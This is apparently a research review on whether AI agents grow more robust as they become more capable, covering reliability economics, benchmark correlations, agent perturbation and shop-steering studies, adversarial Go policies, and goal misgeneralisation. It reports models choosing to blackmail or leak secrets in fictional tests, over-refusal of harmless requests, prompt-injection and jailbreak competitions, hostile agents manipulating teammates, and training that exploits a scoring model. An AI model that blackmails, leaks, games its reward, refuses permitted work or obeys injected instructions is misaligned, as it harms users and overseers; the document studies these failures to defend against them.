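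They disagreed more sharply in the comments, over anomaly detection. Christiano's group was working on ways to tell when a model reaches its output by an unusual internal mechanism. He doubted that realistic failures of driverless cars involve the distinctions his group was trying to detect. He said that cars have far more pressing problems, and that anyone who wants to make them reliable should find out which failures matter most and deal with those. He thought that testing and training models on deliberately hostile inputs was more likely to serve both that purpose and his group's. Casper answered that any misaligned model has a bug, in the sense that some inputs make it do bad things, and that he struggled to think of a tool that would find only such bugs. Another participant suggested a lie detector, which would not improve a car that crashes because the car is not hiding an ability to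 drive safely. Casper thought that the method behind such a detector could have other uses.

The commercial argument holds only if carmakers pay to develop tools for catching a deceptive AI. Casper may well be right that most such tools would have some use in a car, but if cars have more pressing problems, carmakers will spend the money on those. Better object detectors and maps would sell more rides but do little to show whether an agent is hiding what it knows.

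### Failures that nobody pays to prevent

Companies have good reason to fix a failure that customers notice and an update can repair, but much less reason to prevent harm that is rare, comes late, or falls on other people. During the blackout, for example, Waymo's stalled cars delayed an ambulance that was not carrying a Waymo passenger.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) measures reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.999% is five. If a customer gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, going from two nines to three cuts failures from ten a year to one, which the customer will gladly pay for. Going from five to six cuts them from one every hundred years to one every thousand, which no customer could notice. But across a million such customers, the sixth nine prevents 9,000 failures a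 year.

The developer would see those failures even if individual customers did not, and newspapers would report the worst of them, so a large company has some reason to keep improving. This incentive works for failures that have already happened, but it does much less to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened and could happen only once. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that most products become reliable enough that the remaining risk is acceptable, whereas with existential risk each further nine of reliability is still worth a great deal. If catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average.

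A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $500 billion of damage, mostly to strangers. The expected damage is $500 million a year. If the developer is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is at most $50 million a year, so it would lose money on a safeguard that costs $100 million a year, even though society would be much better off with it. Liability law can make the company pay for harm to strangers, but only until it is bankrupt. A regulator can require the safeguard, as California's did when it took Waymo off the freeways, but then the company adds it because of the law rather than pressure from customers.

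Shah's point that extinction would hurt the developers too is a partial answer. It gives them a reason to prevent the kind of disaster that sales do least to prevent, but only if they believe in the danger. A cautious company also bears the whole cost of its caution, while its rivals share the benefit.

Hendrycks and Mazeika say that problems are more likely to be neglected when they do not fit short-term corporate incentives or mainly concern rare but very damaging events. Critch could therefore be right that robustness in general will get plenty of attention by 2030, even if robustness to such events gets little.

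### Robustness that comes free with capability

Research on robustness can also make AI more capable, which brings its own dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this a capabilities externality. They advise researchers to measure how a new method affects both a safety score and general ability, and to prefer methods that raise the safety score without much effect on general ability. In one of their examples, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar images, but some methods improve detection with hardly any gain in accuracy.

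In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow capability. They gave each chat model a capability score, the single number that best summarised its results on a dozen ordinary tests. They then compared how this score and each safety test ranked the models. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means they are reversed. For image models, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

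| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs that are hard to classify (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Language questions chosen to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Typos, paraphrases and similar changes to text (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model (TAP) | −42.8% |
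| Small changes to an image, computed to cause an error (PGD) | −41.8% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a company presents ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. But the close tie supports the commercial argument, because companies that compete to build better models will improve the handling of odd photographs and typos even if nobody asks them to. This competition did not improve resistance to deliberate attackers, against whom more capable models tended to do slightly worse.

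These figures compare different models, so they do not show that robustness research speeds up capabilities. A bigger model can be both more robust and more capable without either improvement causing the other. To test for an externality, researchers would have to apply a robustness method to one model and see what else changed, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

Later tests partly support this. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same concept, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The way a test is marked also mattered a good deal, since tests that use a language model as the judge resembled one another more than tests of the same concept did. This might explain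 some of the gap between jailbreaks and older attacks on text, but it hardly explains the gap between the two image tests.

Task success is the closest measure we have of what customers pay for in an agent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more knowledge did better at simulated retail customer service, with a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models. But knowledge correlated negatively with safe behaviour in fictional scenarios that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets. That correlation was −0.44 across 21 models, though it shrank to −0.16 with newer models included, and the true figure could be near zero. These results give little sign that capability stops agents from blackmailing people, though they are too weak to show that it makes blackmail more likely.

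Developers seem to get better results when they spend money directly on safety. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, concludes that training specifically for safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. Telling an agent in its prompt to behave safely achieves less, typically cutting unsafe behaviour by only 5–10%, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Effective methods therefore exist for at least some of these failures, but a developer has to decide to pay for them.

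### What developers report and promise

Developers' published test scores are indirect evidence of what they pay for. Major AI companies often present benchmark results as signs of safety progress when they release a model, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Desai and colleagues found that the only social bias result in recent commercial releases is often accuracy on a test called BBQ. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with other measures of bias, so a company can improve its published bias result just by making its model better at reasoning.

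Some kinds of safety may even hurt sales. In data from Desai and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Customers notice immediately when a model refuses a harmless request, but they may never learn that it refused to help someone else commit a crime.

Models of similar ability differ widely in how well they behave, which suggests that the market does not enforce a common standard. In the blackmail and leaking scenarios of Wang and colleagues, Mistral-Large chose to blackmail or leak in 85% of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Differences between developers remained large after an adjustment for knowledge. The scenarios are fictional, the study included only a few models from each developer, and something other than spending on safety could explain the differences. Still, companies were selling all these models at the same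 time.

Shah, who works at an AI company, said in a 2025 interview that his team usually plans for problems three months to five years ahead, and that if it were not ready for one it might slow down, pause development or talk to governments. This is a longer horizon than quarterly sales would require. But Shah was sceptical of firm safety commitments, because the best course of action changes as research advances and because a company that wants to get out of a commitment will find a way. Anthropic had already softened some of the strong wording in the first version of its safety policy, and the third version, released after the interview, mostly dropped the word "commitment". Shah thought the earlier softening was right. He preferred to give outside evaluators enough access to judge a company's work in detail, although he was not sure that the political climate would allow it. Such evaluators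 could look for failures that customers never see.

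## Do agents become more robust as they become more capable?

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models handled unusual photographs and typos better, but deliberate attacks slightly worse. An agent that runs a company for years will face both kinds of problem, because it will work from outdated documents and misprinted invoices and deal with people who profit from its mistakes. If capability gains alone protected agents against both, developers would have much less safety work left.

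Average-case robustness is how well a system does under typical disturbances, and worst-case robustness is how well it does under the most damaging ones an opponent can find. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word an invoice, and an agent pays the wrong amount for one of them. If the wordings arrive at random, the agent pays the right amount 99.99% of the time, but if a fraudster has found the bad wording and always uses it, the agent always pays the wrong amount.

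Training objectives can differ in the same way. Let f(x) be the system's output for an input x, y the correct output, and L a penalty for errors. Ordinary training chooses f to minimize the average penalty, E[L(f(x), y)]. Worst-case training chooses f to minimize the average penalty under the most damaging change to each input, E[max L(f(t(x)), y)], where the maximum is over a set T of changes t that leave the correct output the same.

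Driverless cars mostly face ordinary hazards, such as floods, that nobody designed to fool them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares these cars with agents that browse the web and send emails, and points out that such agents also have to deal with adversaries, which cars rarely do.

### Agents that work from faulty information

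*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models against typical disturbances. It used 25 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law from the APEX-Agents benchmark, and 25 tasks from Toolathlon that require work across several software applications. An agent starts each task with a user's request, a written procedure, notes from earlier conversation and descriptions of its tools. In each of these four sources, the researchers removed something the agent needed, added something irrelevant, or inserted something wrong.

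Every model attempted every task once with clean information and once with each of the twelve kinds of disturbance, for a total of 300 disturbed runs per model on each benchmark. One language model wrote the disturbances, and another rejected any that altered the goal or made the task impossible. When a disturbance removed an essential fact, the agent could still get that fact by asking a simulated user.

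The table gives each model's loss, the percentage by which disturbances lower its score. A model that scores 80 with clean information and 60 with disturbances loses 25%. The capability index comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

| Model | Capability index | Loss on office tasks (APEX-Agents) | Loss on software tasks (Toolathlon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 15.8% | 11.6% |
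| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 2.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 43.1% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 27.4% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 14.1% | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 15.5% | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 40.5% | 22.1% |

Every model did worse on both benchmarks, with an average loss of 21.8% on the office tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others, which gives some support to the idea that agents become more robust as they become more capable. But the link is weak, and with only ten models it could be due to chance.

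The two DeepSeek models differ by one point in capability, yet on the office tasks one lost 4.4% and the other 46.6%. They lost almost the same amount on the software tasks, so the larger loss came from something about the office tasks rather than from general fragility. Some of the spread in the table must be noise, since a clean Toolathlon score of 28% means seven successes out of 25. Noise is much less likely to explain a drop from 88 to 47 over 300 runs. To learn how an agent will handle faulty documents in a law firm, a buyer would have to test it on faulty legal documents.

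Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed the disturbed version of a task after succeeding at the clean version. In 27 of them, the model's written reasoning contained no sign that anything might be wrong. Two contained a passing doubt, and in the last the model identified a problem and gave up without asking the user. None of the 30 contained any suspicion that the instructions, notes or tools were at fault.

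In one of the office tasks, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The answer is the target's earnings ($466 million) times the difference between the multiple of earnings at which the market values the buyer (17.1) and the multiple the buyer pays (4.5), which comes to about $5.9 billion. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes, although it still appeared twice in the slides the agent had been given. The agent multiplied the other two numbers and reported $2.1 billion, which is the price of the acquisition, not the value it adds.

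Obvious damage was often less harmful than subtle damage. For Hunyuan-3-High, removing a tool or adding a fake one cut the success rate by about five percentage points, while a false description of a real tool cut it by 21. A missing tool produces an error message, but a tool with a false description still runs. This is a problem for any fallback that depends on the agent noticing trouble. An agent that asked for help whenever it expressed doubt in its reasoning would have asked in at most three of those 30 failures.

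### A shop with something to sell

Online shops arrange their pages to sell some products more than others. This falls between an accident and an attack, since the shop is not trying to break the agent but does gain from some of its mistakes. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in nine simulated marketplaces. Each task has exactly one product that meets all the user's requirements and is best on every preference the user stated. The agent shops in two versions of the marketplace with the same products, prices and facts, but one version also uses eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, biased search rankings and extra charges that appear late.

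Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of runs in the neutral version and 17.3% in the steering version. The steering version contains no false prices or features, and the agent can find every relevant fact before it buys. For GPT-5.6-Sol at a low reasoning setting, sponsored placement alone cut the rate from 100% to 63.3%, and all eight steering techniques together cut it to 51.7%.

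Newer models bought the best product far more often in the steering version of the general shop. At low reasoning settings, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought it, while GPT-5.5 did in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6-Sol in 51.7%. A high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate to 90.0%. This is the clearest evidence in either study that greater capability can make agents more robust, although GPT-5.5 stopped improving at about 50% even with more reasoning.

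Those tasks had about 70 products each. Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6-Sol, still at the high setting, a catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. In the neutral version, it again found the best product in 90.0% of runs, so the larger catalogue was not too hard for it. With steering, it never found the best product in 50 runs. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

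More experiments showed how the steering worked. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, agents looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. Agents also invented priorities. For instance, when a user asked for a light laptop with a long battery life, GPT-5.6-Sol usually picked, from the laptops it had looked at, the one that was best on whichever quality the user mentioned first. Some agents found the right product but rejected it because they had misread or forgotten a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the full price.

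The researchers designed a decision procedure to correct these faults. Before browsing, the agent turns the request into a fixed list of requirements, preferences and any priorities the user stated. Before buying, it can call a checking tool that requires it to explain, from what it has seen, why it has searched enough and why no missing or conflicting fact could change its choice. With this procedure, GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in the large, steering catalogue in 12 of 15 runs (80%).

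Giving the model the same advice as a written instruction achieved only 13.3%, even though it made the agent work almost as long. The fixed list alone achieved 6.7% and the checking tool alone 66.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the agent account for its search before it spent any money. Sometimes the agent searched more widely before calling the tool simply because the tool was available. In the smaller shop, the full procedure took about 2.6 times as long as ordinary browsing.

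The procedure did little for a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, which rose from 0% to 4.2% in the smaller shop. To benefit, a model has to keep to its list over a long session, use the checking tool properly and operate the browser without errors. After Li and colleagues trained the model on examples of these skills, it reached 22.9%. Capability therefore improves robustness here, but partly because a more capable model can follow a careful procedure that someone else designed.

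Shopping is a favourable case for such a procedure because a catalogue is finite and one item best meets the user's wishes. An agent deciding which business to enter has no complete list of possible businesses to check. The simulated shops also did not adapt to the agent, as a real shop that lost sales to the checking tool probably would.

### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training is the standard way to improve worst-case robustness. Developers search for inputs that make the system fail, train it to handle them, and repeat. This approximates the maximum in the formula above, since the system learns from the most damaging changes the search can find.

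*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) applies this to language models by training an attacker and a defender against each other. It reports tests with three established attack programs that adapt to the model they attack. Their success rates fell from 45.0%, 48.8% and 61.6% against the original model to 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% against the trained one. The defence was weakest against GCG, the program with the 25.3% rate. GCG's prompts often look like gibberish, so they were the least similar to those used in training, which had concentrated on prompts that a person could read.

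Zaremba and colleagues identify the underlying difficulty as the set T, the changes an attacker might make. Adversarial training requires developers to specify these changes, but nobody can list them in advance. They compare the result to a game of whack-a-mole, in which developers train against known attacks and attackers find new ones. They quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini on the field's record: "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

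One response is to automate the search for failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MAESTRO, which trains an agent on the combinations of opponents and environments in which it falls furthest short of what it could achieve. Another method, MADRID, divides a simulated football pitch into 160 cells and searches each for situations that expose a trained player's weaknesses. A third applies a similar search to language models, and Meta used it to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models. These searches cover many more cases than a human team could invent, but only within the kinds of variation that their designers chose to include, a limit they share with Waymo's synthetic traffic scenarios.

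### A superhuman Go program and its weak opponents

The board game Go ought to be an easy place to achieve worst-case robustness. The best programs play far better than any human. An opponent can only place stones on a board, and a program trained to win is already trained to resist opponents. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, nevertheless trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading program, at superhuman settings. (Adam Gleave was also one of the five optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed.)

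The opponent was weak enough for human amateurs to beat. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learnt to carry it out without a computer's help. A novice can learn to defend against it after a short explanation.

KataGo's developers began adding examples of such positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one, they trained KataGo for nine rounds, each against an opponent that had learnt to beat the previous version. For the other, they built a new program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network that Go programs usually use.

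The training defences worked against the original attack. The researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program, with the results below. KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and examining 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Defence | New opponent's win rate | Continuations examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Examples added to training (December 2023 version) | 91% | 512 |
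| Examples added to training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last opponent in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, opponent trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the old ring. The variations looked similar to a human player and were about equally easy to handle, but each defended program had learnt to deal with only particular rings. The one attack that didn't use a ring was the 91% attack, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones. Training that opponent took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the separately trained opponent in the table took less than 5% as much as its victim.

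The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained opponent won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 continuations, but 4% when it examined 4,096. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a plainer account of the work, reports that new attacks required more computing power than attacks on the undefended program.

Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist any fixed attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against all of them. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, and faster ways of finding attacks would allow more rounds. They also suggest defences that update while an opponent is still learning, much as Waymo updates its fleet after a failure. Their results show that a program with superhuman skill can still have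 a weakness that amateurs can understand, even in a game built around opponents. A robust Go program may still be possible, and the KataGo versions they tested are now more than two years old.

### More time to think

KataGo uses more computing power during play when it examines more continuations. Reasoning models likewise use more when they write a longer chain of thought before answering. In the OpenAI study, Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this extra computation protects language models from attack. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and gave them no special training against the attacks.

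In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem after an attacker inserted text telling it to answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions to output a particular word. In most such tests, attacks succeeded less often as the model reasoned longer, and in many the success rate approached zero. Longer reasoning also improves performance on ordinary tasks, whereas many older defences reduced it.

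Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between each took about 16 attempts, so robustness increased unevenly.

Longer reasoning did not help much when the rule was vague. An automated attacker reworded harmful questions to look like requests for general information, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues think that many of the resulting answers did not clearly break the model's policy, so they blame the rule and the grading more than the model. In their view, a safe response requires that the model can tell instructions from data, that a clear rule exists, and that the model knows the rule and applies it to the case at hand. More reasoning helps the model apply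 the rule, but there may be no written rule for an agent in an unfamiliar line of business.

At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in typical runs, apparently because the model got stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers could also make the model reason less than usual, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that tested agents under harsher conditions, hosted by the security company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people tried to make agents in 44 simulated workplaces break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 leading models. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly. Attacks hidden in documents,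 web pages or other data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack made the model break the rules in 20–60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and for most models ten attacks were enough in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had already worked on some model, so an attacker starting from nothing would do worse. But attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on others too, so one discovery could affect many companies' agents at once.

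More capable models were only slightly more robust in the competition, with many exceptions. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and better at standard tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. These results conflict less than they may seem to with OpenAI's successes, which came mainly from tests with simple, explicit rules, while the competition set determined people against agents with realistic rules and many possible routes of attack. All these models are now old, and the gains that Li and colleagues found between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol suggest that newer ones may do better, but that test included no attacker who studied the agent and tried again.

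In teams of agents, greater capability can help the attacker. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) put one hostile agent in a team and told it to manipulate the others into a harmful action. The attack succeeded more often with a larger Llama model than with a small one (81.7% of cases versus 67.6%), and more often with GPT-4.1 than with GPT-4o mini (75.5% versus 62.4%). The researchers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. But the hostile agent always ran on the same model as its victims, so with larger models the attacker was also more persuasive. Qwen3, a reasoning model, had the lowest rate, 40.1%.

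The experiment is hard to interpret because it doesn't separate the effect of a stronger attacker from that of a weaker defender. But this also makes it realistic, since attackers can usually buy a better model if defenders can.

### Why a small failure rate is not small enough

There is a theoretical argument that larger models should be more robust even in the worst case. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider a model that learns a new task from N examples in its prompt while an adversary shifts the kind of task it faces by up to a distance ρ. They prove that the model's expected error is at most

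L₀ + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term that shrinks like 1/N.

Here L₀ is the error without an adversary, d is the number of quantities that define a task, m measures the model's capacity, and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. The second term shrinks as capacity grows. From this they derive that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows in proportion to √m, so a model needs four times the capacity to withstand a shift twice as large.

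The third term does not contain m, so the bound supports this rule only while the second term dominates. Beyond that point, extra capacity helps little unless the model also gets more examples. The proof covers a highly simplified, single-layer model that solves linear regression problems. Zhang and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour in 21 real language models, but none had more than 7 billion parameters and the match was only qualitative. The result makes it plausible that size helps, but it is weak evidence about an agent that has tools and faces a determined opponent.

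By contrast, FAR.AI, the research non-profit behind the later Go experiments, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that worst-case robustness will probably continue to lag behind average-case capability. The paper gives a 20% chance that the problem is solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it is solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it is never solved. It would count the problem as solved even if an opponent could still trick a system out of some resources, as long as nobody could practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe.

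They acknowledged that capability often helps. Many systems are easy to fool because they are incompetent, and they thought it possible that truly human-level systems would be naturally robust. But they also pointed to a decade of slow progress and to a "robustness tax", their term for the ordinary performance lost by adding a defence. One defence for image classifiers, for example, reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs of faces from 99.43% to 94%. KataGo's developers devoted well under 1% of its training games to known weaknesses, while Tseng and colleagues, who cared more about robustness than playing strength, used 18%. The argument about the tax is weaker now that longer reasoning can improve both robustness and ordinary performance, though it takes more time and computing power.

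The most important point in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* for highly capable AI is that the opponent may be the AI system itself. Developers often train a main model using a second model that scores its answers. Training pushes the main model towards whatever scores highest, including bad answers that the scoring model rates highly by mistake. This can happen without any hostile intent in the main model, because the training process itself searches for high-scoring answers. A scoring model that is right about 99.9% of ordinary answers may be a poor guide once training has concentrated on the other 0.1%. The paper rates this danger as high when the scores directly shape training, and lower when developers use the scoring model only for a final check, since the main model then has little chance to learn by trial and error.

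As agents have become more capable, they have so far become better at handling ordinary problems, though unevenly, and the latest models resist commercial steering far better than those of two years ago. Resistance to attackers who keep searching for weaknesses has improved more slowly, and mostly where developers worked on it directly or where the rules were clear. It is reasonable to expect future agents to make fewer mistakes than current ones when they work with faulty documents, but the evidence does not justify the same confidence about attackers. If an agent had learnt the wrong goal, greater robustness would only make it pursue that goal more dependably.

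The gap matters because an attacker who can try many times is likely to find even rare failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and 100 attempts, that is 63%. If a developer cuts p to 0.1%, the chance falls to under 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts is back at 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts. As AI makes it easier to run more attempts, a defender has to keep reducing the failure rate to stay equally safe.

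The acceptable failure rate also falls as an agent gains power. Suppose an agent can be tricked in 1% of its transactions. If it can approve refunds of $200, the expected loss is $2 per transaction. If it can transfer $2 million, the expected loss is $20,000, and the developer would have to make failures 10,000 times rarer to bring it back to $2. An attacker would also have reason to search much longer for a trick that works, because the sum is larger.

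## Can an agent work out the intended goal in a situation its training never covered?

An agent can be hard to confuse and hard to trick and still pursue the wrong goal. Developers often teach an agent its goal by rewarding it, but if two goals never conflict during training, pursuing either one earns the same reward. The developers may not discover which goal the agent learnt until it reaches a situation where the two require different actions.

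### What the reward leaves open

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in a very simple case, the game CoinRun. OpenAI researchers introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels. With enough training levels, their agents learnt to play almost perfectly. But every coin was at the far right, so more training on those levels could not favour "get the coin" over "go right". Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, and it still learnt to go right.

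They then tested whether the agent had learnt to move right or to reach the wall beside which the coin usually lay, using levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and went through it every time. However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The system therefore contained two different wrong goals, and a developer who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

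Agents behaved similarly in mazes. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the reward didn't distinguish between the two. Another agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth picking up. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory display.

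More varied training can correct such faults, and sometimes a little variety is enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that an agent learnt to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth. An agent trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Concept extrapolation is meant for cases where the developers, unlike these researchers, do not know what to vary.

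### Smiling faces and the word "happy"

Stuart Armstrong, a former senior researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, co-founded Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman. He explained concept extrapolation in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. A goal depends on certain features of the world, and it becomes ambiguous when features that always occurred together no longer do. Armstrong calls this "model splintering". Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept sensibly to the new situation, as physicists did with energy when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Some concepts can be extended in more than one way. For example, the everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

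His example for AI uses pictures of faces with captions. In training, every smiling face has the caption "happy" and every unsmiling face has the caption "sad". The AI earns a reward for the happy pictures. At least two goals fit this perfectly:

| Picture | Seen in training? | Reward if the goal is smiles | Reward if the goal is captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, "happy" | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| No smile, "sad" | Yes | 0 | 0 |
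| Smile, "sad" | No | 1 | 0 |
| No smile, "happy" | No | 0 | 1 |

Now suppose the AI becomes able to edit captions. If it has learnt the caption goal, it can earn the full reward by printing "happy" on every picture, whatever the face looks like. An AI that extrapolates concepts would first notice that faces and captions no longer have to match. It would then form several candidate goals that agree on the first two rows of the table and differ on the others. Finally, it would choose one, act in a way that does reasonably well on all of them, or ask a person.

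The AI needs some way to tell which features that always appear together in training can occur separately. Armstrong illustrates this with images that show one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also distinguishes the images, so there are hundreds of features. New examples can narrow the list even if nobody has labelled them. If the AI sees images with a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "top digit" and "bottom digit". Different candidates become useful if it sees images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

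Other researchers have built methods on the same principle. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains one model with several outputs. In outline, training minimises

(errors of all outputs on the labelled examples) + λ × (overlap between the outputs on new, unlabelled examples),

where λ sets how strongly the method pushes the outputs apart. Every output has to fit the old data, but the outputs do best if they disagree about the new data. One might follow the face and another the caption. A second step then picks the best output.

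*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) measures the problem by the share of examples on which a misleading rule gives the right answer. If the share is 1, as with "go right" in the original CoinRun levels, no labelled example can show that the rule is wrong. Moving a few coins brings the share just below 1, which is why a small change in training can achieve so much. The paper also found that diversification methods are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. Developers cannot ensure that an agent gets suitable examples if they cannot predict what it will encounter.

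### Acting on several goals at once

If the agent cannot tell which candidate goal is right, it can try to satisfy all of them. In the public question session *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong gave the example of a superintelligence trained on videos of happy people. It might conclude that its trainers want happy people or that they want more videos. He would like it to pursue both goals, even though the goal of making more videos fits the training better.

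The agent's plan depends heavily on how it combines the goals. Suppose, with invented prices, that it has $100, that making one person happy costs $10 and that making a video costs $1. If it maximises the average of the two counts, it spends all its money on 100 videos, because they are cheaper, and makes no one happy. If it maximises log(people) + log(videos), each further video adds less than the one before, and the best plan is to spend $50 on each goal, which gives 5 happy people and 50 videos.

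On the AXRP podcast, Armstrong suggested logarithms as one way to do this, though he called such cautious combinations a placeholder for a full method. They also waste money, since half the budget in the example still goes on videos that nobody wanted. With 100 candidate goals that each needed separate spending, the intended one would get 1% of the budget.

Caution also fails when two candidate goals are exact opposites. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, imagined an AI that has seen him prefer a higher bank balance. The AI could extrapolate that he will always prefer it, or that he will prefer a lower balance once the Bitcoin blockchain, a record that grows every day, passes a certain length. After that point, the two goals cancel out and the AI has no reason to do anything. Armstrong replied that nothing in Filan's behaviour supports a sudden reversal, so the AI should ignore it, much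 as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse on some future date. He also argued that strange candidates would tend to cancel one another. For every candidate in which someone suddenly stops caring about human life, there is another in which they care twice as much, so on average they care as much as before.

This handles arbitrary reversals fairly well. It helps less when values really conflict, and Armstrong accepted that cautious combination fails when one possible goal is to increase suffering and another is to reduce it.

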